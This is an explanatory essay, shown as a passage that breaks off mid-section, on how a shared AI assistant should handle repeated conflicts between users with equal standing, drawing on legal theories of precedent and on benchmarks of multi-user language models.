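# Should an assistant treat two users with opposed requests the same way twice?

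## What would it mean to treat opposed requests the same way twice?

A shared assistant is one AI system that takes requests from several people and can affect all of them. Examples include an agent in a team's chat channel, a household robot, and a thermostat that three housemates talk to. These people sometimes make opposed requests, meaning requests that the assistant cannot all grant. Such conflicts tend to recur, and when one does, the assistant has already decided a similar case. Judges and legal scholars have argued for centuries about how far a past ruling should bind the next one, and philosophers and economists have written about sharing scarce things by turns or by lot. Both bodies of work are relevant to shared assistants, although neither began with them.

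Ana and Ben work on the same team with equal standing, and nobody has told the assistant to favour either of them. They clash three times in one week.

Ana and Ben both want the team's only meeting room on Thursday afternoon. Ana has a client deadline on Friday and Ben has nothing pressing, so the assistant gives the room to Ana. The room is a scarce good, because only one of them can have it.

They are also writing a handbook together, and the assistant edits the file. Ana asks for British spelling and Ben for American, and the assistant chooses British. A spelling rule is a shared standard, so it matters far more that they both use the same one than which one it is.

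The dispute over money is different. A written policy lets the team pay for taxis home "after late work". Ana takes a taxi at eight in the evening and asks the assistant to charge it to the team. Ben asks it to refuse because he thinks eight is not late. The assistant pays. Ana is claiming that the policy already entitles her to the money, not asking for a share of something or proposing a convention, so the assistant has to decide whether she is right.

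A week later all three clashes return, and both of them expect the assistant to be consistent.

### Same winner, same rule, same procedure

On the second Thursday, Ben has the client deadline and Ana has nothing pressing. The assistant could keep the winner the same by giving Ana the room again because she had it last week. Or it could keep the rule the same and give the room to whoever has the nearer deadline, who is now Ben. Either of them could reasonably accuse the assistant of inconsistency.

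An assistant can also be consistent by using the same procedure each time. Suppose nobody had mentioned deadlines on the first Thursday, and the assistant had tossed a coin and Ana had won. Doing the same now would mean tossing a coin again. Ben would then have a one-half chance of getting the room, whereas the deadline rule would give it to him for certain and "same winner" would give it to Ana. The toss might produce the same result as one of those rules, but only by chance.

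This is awkward in practice because "Ana got the room" could be the result of a standing arrangement that she has the room on Thursdays, a rule about deadlines, a habit of serving whoever asks first, or a coin flip. An assistant that knows only the outcome can choose Ana again, but it needs to know the reason to apply the same rule.

The handbook example supports the opposite conclusion. When Ben drafts a new chapter and asks for American spelling again, keeping to British means that Ana gets her way twice, but this is because the rest of the book is already in British spelling, not because of who she is. Tossing a coin again for each chapter would be a consistent procedure, but it would leave the book with two spellings.

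Suppose Ben takes a taxi at eight this week, and Ana, who has changed her mind about the budget, objects. Repeating the winner looks close to absurd, because it would mean refusing Ben the money that Ana got on identical facts. Repeating the rule would mean paying him. If the procedure is to read the policy afresh each time, the result depends on whether the second reading matches the first.

So far the same two people have come back, but often the second dispute is between two others. Suppose Carla and Dev want the room, and one of them has a deadline. The "same winner" rule can't apply to them, since neither has won or lost before, though the deadline rule and the coin still can. But Carla and Dev took no part in the first dispute and may never have heard of it. If Ana or Ben loses this week, that loss can be set against a win last week, but their history can't make up for a loss by Carla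 or Dev, or at least not in any way the loser would notice.

People who build shared assistants already choose among these kinds of consistency, though not under these names. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) starts with a household robot that gets conflicting requests. One family member wants the kitchen counter left alone because of fresh caulking, and another, who doesn't know this, wants the groceries put there. The paper then considers three other settings. In an office, the assistant allots meeting rooms by a rule that puts client consultations first, then team meetings, then brainstorming sessions, then everything else. In a smart home, three housemates use a procedure, settling clashes over the temperature by talking. In a care home, a robot serves residents in alphabetical order of their first names. This is formally a rule too, but it always favors the same one of any two residents,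 so Ana would be served before Ben every time, whatever Ben's circumstances.

Twelve people then used the system to draw up weekly plans. Ten thought that finding and settling conflicts was a suitable job for an AI system. Seven also saw the system miss preferences, misjudge conflicts or resolve them inconsistently. One complained that the system sometimes followed their preferences over a roommate's and sometimes did the reverse, and said, "This unpredictability makes it hard to work with or plan around."

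The study is small, and the complaint does not settle which kind of sameness the participant found lacking. A good rule will pick different winners from week to week when the reasons change, but this participant could see no pattern, and there may have been none. For the temperature setting, the instructions that Lee and colleagues print fix a normal level of 70 degrees but give no order of priority for clashes. Forgetting is another likely source of inconsistency. Each setting had 60 preferences and schedule entries and 12 conflicts. A single chat agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, retrieved only about half of the entries, and in its worst setting it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. The multi-agent system that the participants used did much better, but an assistant that overlooks different facts on different days will decide like cases differently even if the rule stays the same.

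### How several users reach one model

Chat models mostly learn from conversations between one user and one assistant. The format gives each message a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that there is only one user role, and that the later stage of training on human preferences typically combines everyone's preferences into a single score. When Ana and Ben both write to the assistant, the software in between usually puts their requests into one user message, with a name in front of each line. OpenAI's *Chat* reference lists an optional name field on each user message, which keeps the speakers separate but still gives them the same role. In either case one of the two requests has to come first, and the order alone can change a model's decision.

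The model also retains nothing from last Thursday. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A test feature can store a conversation on the server, but it expires five minutes after the last request, too soon to help with a clash that returns after a week. The same guide notes that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a model may be given a "previous decision" that no model ever made.

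Any memory of the first clash therefore comes from the product, and products differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, in which one Claude serves everyone in a channel. Anyone there can redirect a task that a colleague started, and Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* adds that everyone in a channel has the same access. This product can put colleagues in Ana and Ben's situation. According to Anthropic, Claude keeps notes for each channel, not for each person, and the notes can include decisions its members made. Anyone in the channel can read and change them, so Ben, having lost the room, could ask Claude to correct the entry.

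SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a team shares one bot that keeps separate context and memories for each user. If Ana and Ben each ask for the room in a private conversation, the bot's memories for Ana might include last week's decision while its memories for Ben do not. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) explained at launch that ChatGPT would not create memories from group chats. The company has since been winding the feature down, and its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives July 9, 2026 as the date when users could no longer start a group chat.

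The wording of a note matters as much as its existence. "Ana has the room on Thursdays" will lead to the same winner next time, "the nearer deadline gets the room" to the same rule, and "toss for the room" to the same procedure. Anthropic advises users to keep entries short and to store stable facts, not a running log of events. That advice is sensible for most purposes, but it carries a risk for disputes, because the reason for a decision is most easily lost in a short note.

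### What tests of shared assistants measure

The most thorough test of models with several users is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues ran on 26 models. They describe the assistant's task as choosing, from a set $F$ of permitted actions, the action $a$ with the highest weighted total

$$W(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, and $U_i(a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves user $i$, given that user's private context and authority level. The weight $w_i$ is the user's priority, which someone outside the model sets in advance. The set $F$ contains the actions that an explicit policy permits, given the shared context. For example, the policy rules out serving a junior user at the expense of a senior one who wants the opposite.

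If Ana and Ben have equal weights in the formula and each values the room at 1, the total is 1 whoever gets it, so the result is a tie. If the room is worth 2 to whoever has a deadline, the total is higher if Ana gets it on the first Thursday and Ben on the second, so the formula gives the same results as the deadline rule. The formula doesn't account for last week's decision unless someone writes it into the context, the policy or the utilities.

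The conflict task in the benchmark never reaches such a tie. In a typical case a chief executive orders a halt to new model development and a company-wide announcement, while an engineer asks to carry on and to post updates on a personal blog. One set of 304 scenarios, with two to ten users each, tests selection: the model lists which instructions it accepts and which it refuses. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\text{accepted} \cap \text{valid}|}{|\text{accepted}| + |\text{valid}|}$$

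and it falls both when the model accepts a wrong instruction and when it rejects a right one. Another 1,298 scenarios test execution, meaning whether the response meets checkable demands such as a limit of 100 words.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score for selecting the right instructions, 97.3 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at 96.9. Carrying out the instructions is a separate skill, and nearly every model did this less accurately when the requests conflicted. The last two columns below split execution accuracy by whether the users' requests were compatible.

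| Model | Selection score | Execution accuracy | Compatible requests | Conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 64 | 50 |

The competing request causes the drop in some models, but in others the conflict scenarios seem to be harder for some other reason. Yang and colleagues gave four models the top-ranked user's request alone. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

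All of this measures obedience to a ranking. In the execution task, the model is prompted to put the user with higher authority first whenever instructions conflict, but it is given no rule for two users at the same level. A meeting-scheduling task does weight users equally, but success there means finding a time that suits every required attendee, so the model doesn't have to favor one over another. Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with explicit policies and leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work. *Harness-MU* (2026), a later system for several users, also relies on fixed ranks. Its mediator is instructed to always assign "follow" to the highest-authority users. Ana and Ben would both rank highest, so the assistant would have to follow both of their opposed requests, which it cannot do.

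When Yang and colleagues gave the top authority to the most junior job titles and said explicitly that titles did not count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, while the other three models barely changed. If a job title can sway a model that has been told to ignore it, a title might well decide a conflict in which nobody has stated a ranking, though this is a guess based on one model out of four.

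*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) studies a situation closer to Ana and Ben's. Two users rate five options, one of them asks for a joint recommendation, and neither has authority over the other. Du picked cases in which two reasonable rules disagree. In one, the first user gives option C a 1 and option D a 4, and the second gives C a 9 and D a 4. Option C has the highest total, 10 against 8 for D, but D is better for the less satisfied user, who gets a 4 instead of a 1. When given no further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose an option in 93% to 98% of such cases without first asking how to combine the ratings.

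Du also sent the identical prompt twice for 250 of these cases. The chosen option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. None of the three kinds of consistency covers this run-to-run variation, in which the same model gives different answers to the same input. The ratings were identical, so any fixed rule would have given the same option, and nobody had agreed to let chance decide. These were deliberately close calls, and variation is probably rarer where every sensible rule agrees. But two users are most likely to disagree over close calls, and to remember whose option was chosen.

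The rule the models appeared to follow also changed with the material. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices matched the highest total 95.5% of the time with artificial ratings, but 55.6% of the time with real film ratings. When Du named the rule to apply, the three models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so inability does not explain the change. When the user said that the choice of rule was not the model's to make, the models did not choose in all but one of 3,600 answers. They nearly always explained what each rule would lead to and asked which one to use.

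## How does one past decision bind the next?

The models that Du tested could not see their first answer when they gave the second, so the first answer could not bind them. Judges in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, can see their courts' earlier decisions and must generally decide later cases of the same kind the same way, even if they think the earlier decision was wrong. Lawyers call this stare decisis, which means standing by decided things.

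People don't usually treat their own past choices as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a company that orders stationery from a supplier at the start of the year without committing itself to ordering there again. The company may treat its earlier choice as evidence that the supplier is good, but it can reconsider. A precedent is more than evidence, because a later court has to take it into account whether or not the judges find it persuasive. An assistant that serves one person can act like the stationery buyer, but one that decides between people looks more like an institution. This comparison is an inference from the legal writing, and someone would still have to choose to run the assistant that way.

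### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A common law judgment typically sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and the result. Only the ruling, which lawyers call the ratio decidendi, binds later courts. The judges' other remarks are obiter dicta, which later courts need not follow. Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened.

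In the taxi dispute, Ana and Ben disagreed about whether eight o'clock is "late", so the assistant had to interpret the policy. If they had disagreed about when Ana left the office, it would have settled only a fact about one evening.

The scope of a past decision is harder to determine. In one case, someone fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable even though the two had no contract. That ruling could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if the maker is careless. Later courts read the reasoning to decide how broadly the ruling applies. If the assistant wrote only "approved" for the taxi, nobody can tell whether it decided that eight is late or that any time after the office closes is late, and people will have the same argument over a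 taxi at half past seven.

When a later case falls within the ratio, the court can follow the precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference that justifies another result. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it. Its new ruling must keep every condition in the old one, add a condition about reliance on the gift, and still require the first recipient to return the property.

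Overruling is more drastic, since it ends the precedent's force for all later cases. A court that overrules itself usually needs more than the belief that it made a mistake. Some courts require the earlier decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong.

### Bound from above, or bound by itself

Only some courts can overrule a given precedent. The English Court of Appeal cannot overrule the UK Supreme Court's decisions, although it can distinguish them. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) model such a system formally in *When Precedents Clash*. In their model, a decision binds a court only if it came from a higher court or from that same court. They treat the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions, though officially it may depart from them when that appears "right to do so". It normally sits in a larger panel than usual when it overrules one.

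Lower courts have a simple reason to defer to higher ones. Higher court judges are generally better at law, so a lower court that disagrees with them is probably wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to a court's own past decisions, because judges do not get steadily worse over time.

A shared assistant is more like a court bound by its own past decisions than a lower court bound by a higher one. Last Thursday's decision about the room came from the same assistant, perhaps running on an older model, and has no more authority than a decision made today. A written policy from the team's manager is more like a higher court's ruling. The assistant may have to work out whether the policy applies, but it has no authority to cancel it. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues uses ranked users and explicit policies, which puts models in the lower court's position, so its results are of little help in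 deciding how models should treat their own past decisions.

A court decides per incuriam when it does not know of a precedent that binds it, and in Di Florio and colleagues' model such a decision does not bind later courts. An assistant that begins each conversation without access to its earlier decisions would make many decisions of this kind. It could also consult everyone affected before it overrules itself, a safeguard suggested by the UK Supreme Court's larger panel.

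### The reason model

Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher, proposed that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. The philosopher John Horty (2011) gave the proposal a logical form, now known as the reason model.

The model describes a case by its factors, meaning facts that count in favour of one side. Call the sides $A$ and $B$, and let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the sets of factors that favour each. Suppose the court decides for $A$. It also gives a reason $U$, made up of one or more factors from $X_A$, which it takes to be enough for that result. By deciding this way the court has ranked $U$ above anything that $B$ could have relied on:

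$$V \prec U \quad \text{for every set } V \text{ of factors drawn from } X_B$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "has lower priority than". The decision also ranks any larger set of $A$'s factors that contains $U$ above $V$, since extra support for $A$ cannot weaken $A$'s case, but it ranks nothing else.

A later court doesn't have to repeat an earlier court's wording or result. It may decide for either side, provided that its ranking of reasons doesn't contradict an earlier one. Two rankings contradict each other when one puts $U$ above $V$ and the other puts $V$ above $U$.

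In court, a factor always favors the same side. For example, when a company sues over a stolen trade secret, its failure to take security measures always favors the defendant. Between Ana and Ben, a deadline favors whichever of them has it, so the version below lets each factor apply to either user. This adaptation and the rulings that follow are inferences from the legal model.

### Three later clashes over the room

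In a slight variation on the first Thursday, Ana has a client deadline and Ben has the larger group. The assistant gives Ana the room because of her deadline, so it has now ranked a deadline above a larger group.

Carla and Dev want the room next. Carla has a deadline and booked earlier, while Dev has the larger group. The assistant's only possible reason for choosing Dev is the size of his group, but that would rank a larger group above a deadline. This contradicts the decision in Ana's case, so the assistant must give Carla the room. Her deadline would be enough even without the earlier booking. The decision in Ana's case applies even though neither Carla nor Dev took part in that dispute.

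Then Ana has a deadline again, and Ben has a larger group that includes a wheelchair user who can't get into any other free room. Ana's earlier case ranked a deadline above a larger group but not above an access need, so the assistant can distinguish it and give Ben the room. The model permits this but doesn't require it. The assistant could instead give Ana the room, but that would rank a deadline above an access need in future cases.

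If the assistant decides for Ben, the reason it gives determines which later cases the decision settles. If the reason is his access need alone, the assistant must also favor a later user with an access need and a small group over a rival who has only a deadline. If the reason is his access need together with his larger group, the decision doesn't settle that later case.

Finally, the roles reverse, so Ben has the deadline and Ana has the larger group. The assistant must now choose Ben because it chose Ana when she had the deadline.

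The adapted model cannot resolve a clash in which both users have the same kind of reason. If both have a deadline and nothing else separates them, any decision would have to rank a deadline above a deadline. The assistant then needs some method other than weighing reasons.

### Precedent as a rule

An older and simpler view is that a court lays down a rule, much as a legislature does, and later courts apply it. This explains why lawyers care so much about finding the ratio, but it fits other parts of legal practice less well. Judges seldom write their ratio out as a rule, and when they do, later courts do not treat the exact wording as binding. Distinguishing is also odd on this view. Rules are usually meant to treat a whole class of cases alike despite their differences, yet even the lowest court may narrow a precedent because of a difference.

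Defenders reply that courts may amend the rule within the two limits from the trust example. An amendment can only add a condition, and the amended rule must still produce the original result. The assistant could therefore add "unless the rival has an access need" to the rule "a deadline beats a larger group". It could not add "if the user also booked earlier", because Ana had no booking and would have lost under that rule. Horty later proved that this version of the rule account and the reason model allow the same decisions, so the choice between them is mainly about how to explain the practice and what to keep on file.

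Other versions do give different results. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two of them alongside the reason model. On the strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case, whatever else is true. On the result model, the court's stated reason is irrelevant, and a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning it has all the factors that supported the earlier result and no additional ones against it.

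The table shows how each model applies to a later user who has a deadline. In the last row, Ana's original case also included a visiting client, but the assistant did not base its decision on that, and the later user has no visiting client.

| Later clash | Result model | Reason model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and earlier booking against larger group | Deadline wins | Deadline wins | Deadline wins |
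| Deadline against larger group and access need | Open | Open | Deadline wins |
| Deadline against larger group, visiting client now missing | Open | Deadline wins | Deadline wins |

The strict model suits a standing order from a manager who wants no exceptions. For the assistant's own decisions it seems too rigid, since the assistant would have to turn away the wheelchair user because of an earlier dispute in which nobody mentioned access. The result model is too loose. A later user with the same deadline could lose because she has no visitor, even though the assistant never thought the visitor in the earlier dispute was important.

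### Precedent as analogy

Courts also use past decisions in cases that fall outside the ratio. Suppose Carla and Dev both want the team's only projector and, as in Ana's case, Carla has a deadline and Dev has the larger group. Ana's case was about a room, so it does not settle this one. But its reasoning still applies if the assistant chose Ana because a missed client deadline would hurt the whole team, though not if it chose her because small groups work badly in the open office.

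According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an argument by analogy never binds a court. Its weight depends on how close the two cases are, and the court considers it along with everything else. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that strongly supports letting them consent to decorative branding. Letting people consent to boxing gives much weaker support for letting them consent to sadomasochism, though both involve deliberate harm. A court may also refuse to extend a precedent by analogy because it finds the original rationale unconvincing, but it may not distinguish a precedent for that reason.

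Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, gives analogy a larger role. He argues that a judge who respects a precedent must suppose its holding is true and ask what else she would believe if she were convinced of it. His example is a judge in 1971 who doubts that the US Bill of Rights gives people a right to sue that the text does not mention. The Supreme Court is about to decide whether the Fourth Amendment, on searches, contains such a right. Her own case concerns the Third Amendment, on quartering soldiers in homes. She gives a probability of 0.10 to both amendments containing the right, 0.05 to only the Fourth, 0.05 to only the Third, and 0.80 to neither.

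The Supreme Court then finds the right in the Fourth Amendment. The judge has to drop the two possibilities that conflict with this and scale up the other two in proportion:

$$P(\text{Third} \mid \text{Fourth}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

The judge's confidence in a Third Amendment right was 0.15 before the ruling and is now above one half, so she should let the case go ahead, although the precedent concerned a different amendment. A judge who had always thought the two amendments unrelated would barely have changed their estimate. Capps uses this difference to explain how judges can disagree in good faith about how broadly a precedent applies.

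That result is attractive for courts but awkward for an assistant, because an assistant's background beliefs are hard for users to inspect and may change when its developer updates the model. Ana and Ben could check a ranking of deadlines over group size for themselves, but not easily what else the assistant would believe if that ranking were true. The reason model therefore suits binding decisions better, and analogy can guide clashes that no precedent covers.

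### What the assistant would have to record

To apply Ana's case later, the assistant needs a record along these lines:

- **For the user who got the room:** a client deadline the next day.
- **For the other user:** a larger group.
- **Reason:** the deadline was enough to outweigh the larger group.
- **Outcome:** the room went to the user with the deadline.

The record of a decision should include the losing side's factors, which are the easiest to leave out. The note "deadlines get the room" gives the reason for a decision but not what the deadline outweighed. If someone with an access need later competes for the room, the assistant can't tell from that note whether it has already weighed access and rejected it. The record should also include the winner's other factors, if only to show that the assistant did not rely on them. If the assistant later overrules the decision, it should mark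 the record as overruled rather than delete it, so that users can see why the pattern changed.

Because the record uses roles and not names, it still applies when Carla and Dev clash or when Ana and Ben swap places. It needs to include both the facts and the outcome, since *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the two affect models' decisions differently. A model might still misread a complete record and apply the precedent incorrectly.

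### Can a clever decider always find a difference?

No two cases are identical, so a court that dislikes a precedent can look for a difference that makes it inapplicable. In *Realism about Precedent* (2022), an abstract on his blog Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter worries that judges can often do this properly, without ignoring precedents that bind them, because judgments of relevant similarity are "largely unconstrained by law". Such judgments depend on how people sort particulars into general categories. Reasonable people do this differently, and the law gives little guidance on it.

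*Flexible Legal Similarity*, on Overcoming Bias, reports two experiments from the *American Journal of Political Science*, one with undergraduates and one with both undergraduates and law students. Participants read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination case that cited an earlier case as precedent. In both experiments, they were more likely to find the earlier case analogous when its outcome supported their own policy views. The participants were students rather than judges, but the results suggest that people's views can unintentionally affect whether they think a precedent applies.

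A precedent is easier to escape when many different cases are possible. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) works with 26 factors, which can combine in $2^{26}$ ways, or about 67 million. On the result model, that makes it "all too easy" to escape a precedent by pointing to a factor that differs. The reason model reduces the problem but is far from removing it. The paper proposes splitting a dispute into separate issues, each with only a few factors, and applying precedents issue by issue. Fewer than 150 precedents would then be enough to settle every issue, even on the result model.

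The room is much simpler, but one precedent still settles few cases. Suppose the relevant factors are a deadline, an access need, a larger group and an earlier booking. Both users can have a deadline or an access need, but at most one can have the larger group or the earlier booking, which makes $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 144$ possible clashes. Ana's case determines the result in the eight where one user has a deadline and the other has the larger group but no other factor.

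The reason model does rule out some ways of avoiding an earlier decision. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) lists two differences that can distinguish a new case: a factor that helped the earlier winner is missing, or a new factor helps the side that lost. On the reason model, a missing factor matters only if it was part of the stated reason. A new factor has to be a real consideration for the losing side, so the assistant can't distinguish Ana's case by pointing out that it is now March. It also can't cite the larger group, because that group was already there the first time and lost.

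Differences of degree are hard to judge because the result can depend on how the assistant describes them. Suppose Ben's group had seven people and Dev's has twelve. The assistant could describe both as a "larger group" and decide for Carla because of her deadline, or it could treat "more than ten people" as a new factor and decide for Dev. The Stanford Encyclopedia's test is whether the difference makes a better case against the earlier result than the original facts did on their own. If it does, the court can distinguish the precedent without implying that it was wrong. The test is sensible, but the legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons, and the reason model doesn't explain how to make them. Frederick Schauer goes further in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* and questions whether likeness can justify precedent at all, since any two things are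 alike in some ways and unlike in others.

So Leiter is largely right about choosing the factors, and the objection is much weaker once they are fixed. Every distinction also creates a new precedent. If a group of twelve outweighs a deadline when Dev asks, it must also outweigh Dev's deadline when Carla brings twelve people. Parties to a lawsuit may never meet in court again, but colleagues make new requests every week and often swap positions, so a convenient distinction soon works against the person it helped. A team can constrain the assistant further by agreeing on the factors before anyone wants the room, including how large a group must be before its size counts separately. The assistant could then add a factor only by announcing it and applying it to everyone from then on.

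## Does fairness require standing by a decision that now looks wrong?

Agreeing on the relevant factors in advance makes it harder to depart from an earlier decision, which is good only if the decision is worth keeping. Last week the assistant decided that eight o'clock is late and paid for Ana's taxi. This week Ben takes a taxi at eight, and his ride doesn't differ from hers in any relevant way. But when the assistant reads the policy again, it concludes that eight isn't late. It can either pay for Ben's taxi, which it now thinks would be a mistake, or refuse him the money it gave Ana.

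Many people would tell the assistant to pay, because fairness means treating like cases alike. Legal philosophers disagree about whether that principle gives the assistant any reason to pay.

### When are two cases alike?

A common complaint is that the maxim is empty. In *Foolish Consistency* (1996), Peters explains this complaint with an argument from the legal scholar Peter Westen. Suppose a statute lets people practice law if and only if they pass the bar exam. Two candidates are alike for this purpose if both passed, whatever their height or taste in clothing, and the exam is the right point of comparison only because the statute makes it so. "Alike" therefore means "entitled to the same treatment", and the maxim means only that people entitled to the same treatment are entitled to the same treatment, which is undeniable but can't be used to decide a case. Schauer agrees in *On Treating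 Unlike Cases Alike* that the maxim is nearly useless without a substantive criterion of likeness.

*Concept, Principle, and Norm*, an article on equality before the law, shows how much depends on the criterion for calling two cases alike. A court that gives some offenders prison terms 25% longer than others get has treated nobody unequally if those offenders planned their crimes and planning deserves a heavier sentence. The same sentences would be a textbook case of inequality if the court lengthened them because of who the offenders' parents are. The article proposes that two cases are alike when the same decisions would be permissible in each, considered on its own.

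This test is clear, but it doesn't help Ben. If eight isn't late, the rides are alike in that the assistant should have refused to pay for either.

Ben needs a stronger claim, which Peters calls the equality heuristic: the mere fact that one person received a certain treatment is a reason to give it to another in the same situation. Peters illustrates the difference with a clerical error. One candidate fails the bar exam, but a clerk records a pass and he becomes a lawyer. Another candidate then gets the same score. She has no argument for admission under the ordinary maxim, because both of them should have been turned away. She does have one under the equality heuristic, so the heuristic is not empty, though it may be false.

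### Is one mistake a reason for another?

Larry Alexander, the legal theorist who doubts that courts can compare differences of degree, also denies that a past wrong is any reason to repeat it. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, quotes his most extreme example: a past genocide provides no reason of equality, not even a weak one, to continue killing now. Alexander thinks that equality has no weight here at all, so nothing else is needed to outweigh it.

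Alexander also argues that equality gives reasons both for and against repeating a mistake, a point that Peters develops. Every repeated mistake treats someone the same as a person who was treated wrongly, but differently from everyone who was treated rightly. Suppose that eight o'clock doesn't count as late, and that Dev, who read the policy correctly, paid for his own taxi at eight last month. If the assistant pays Ben, it treats him like Ana but unlike Dev.

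Peters adds that the equality heuristic makes a person's treatment depend on who came first. If Ben's ride had come up before Ana's, and the assistant had refused him, equality would now count against paying her. The order is usually an accident and has nothing to do with whether eight is late. Repeating a decision also extends the influence of whatever caused the original one. In Peters's example, a sexist judge lets a bad claim go ahead because he finds the plaintiff attractive. If a later judge follows that ruling for the sake of equality, the first plaintiff's looks affect the outcome of someone else's case.

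Refusing Ben still seems wrong to many people. Peters thinks ordinary justice can explain this without assuming that treating people the same is valuable in itself. When two people in the same position get different results, at least one result is unjust, and people notice. They may also fear the effects of inconsistency, such as a loss of confidence in the courts.

The argument about order is convincing for the taxi, where there is a policy to get right, but less so for the meeting room. Peters himself allows that chance may justly distribute scarce resources, as in a lottery. If Ana and Ben have equally good reasons for wanting the room, neither choice is a mistake, so there is no mistake to repeat.

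### Speaking with one voice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin at first based precedent on the fairness of treating like cases alike. He later appealed to a separate value, integrity, which requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles toward everyone. His evidence was how people react to what he called checkerboard statutes. Suppose the public is evenly split over abortion, and the legislature compromises by allowing it for women born in odd-numbered years and forbidding it for the rest. Dworkin expected almost everyone to find this offensive. Yet if one side is right, the compromise gives half of the women the just result, whereas a total victory for the wrong side would give it to none. He concluded that a value other than justice must explain the reaction, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the motion of other planets.

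Peters replies that justice can explain it if justice concerns reasons as well as results. The statute treats every woman according to an irrelevant fact, her year of birth, even if she gets the right result. He also doubts that such compromises reduce injustice on average. Suppose opinion divides 60 to 40 and nobody knows which side is right. If the majority gets its way entirely, the law is just in all 100 cases or in none, which averages 50. If each side's principle governs a share of the cases equal to its support, the law is just in 60 cases or in 40, which also averages 50.

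Peters extends this reply to precedent by arguing that the courts are separate. The first court doesn't know that the second plaintiff exists, so it isn't sorting the two plaintiffs by an irrelevant fact. This suggests that this part of his argument is weaker for a shared assistant, because one system decides both cases. If it pays for Ana's taxi in one conversation and refuses to pay for Ben's in another, at the same moment and under the same policy, the result is close to a checkerboard.

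A change of mind over a week is easier to defend than variation from run to run. In *Consistency in Administrative Law* (2023), Perry observes that many philosophers think it irrational to hold contradictory beliefs at the same time, but that it is not irrational to believe one day that Johannesburg is South Africa's capital and change one's mind the next. Integrity is therefore a good reason to reduce run-to-run variation, but a poor reason to keep last week's reading of "late" after a real reconsideration.

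Peters concludes that the only good reasons for following precedent are its consequences, such as making decisions easier to predict.

### When reasons leave the decision open

These objections assume that the earlier decision was either right or wrong. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) sets aside cases that reasons settle, since the same reasons will produce the same result without the maxim, and asks about cases where reasons allow more than one result. For example, a court might sentence an armed robber to ten years when anything from eight to twelve would have been appropriate. If a second robber then comes to court on the same facts, twelve years would not be excessive, but he could reasonably ask why he should serve two more years than the first.

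Marmor gives two further examples. A court may have to choose between an option better for economic efficiency and one better for the environment, with no common scale on which to rank them. Or it may have to apply a vague word such as "dishonest" to a borderline white lie. "Late" is vague in the same way. If eight o'clock is a borderline case, neither paying Ana nor refusing Ben is a mistake. Alexander's objection then doesn't apply, nor does Peters's point that one of two different results must be unjust.

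Marmor sees some value in uniformity here. If no reason requires the longer sentence, the second robber may suspect that the judge is prejudiced against him, and an equal sentence would remove the suspicion. But Marmor considers this a weak reason, because published explanations and the right to appeal may reassure people just as well, and a prejudiced judge can usually find some difference between the cases. Uniformity also stops courts from trying other permissible answers. Marmor does not arrive at a general rule.

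The worry about suspicion probably has more force for an assistant. Ben may have nobody to appeal to, and he could reasonably suspect bias, given how job titles affected one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. If the policy permits either answer, paying Ben would remove that suspicion and do little harm. But removing it would not be a good enough reason to pay him if the policy clearly ruled the payment out.

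### Perry's weak principle

Perry argues that fairness can justify following a decision that the court believes was wrong. His main example is a pair of US Supreme Court cases. In 2016 the Court struck down a Texas law that required doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within thirty miles. Four years later it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, even though, according to Perry, most of the justices thought the Texas decision had been a mistake.

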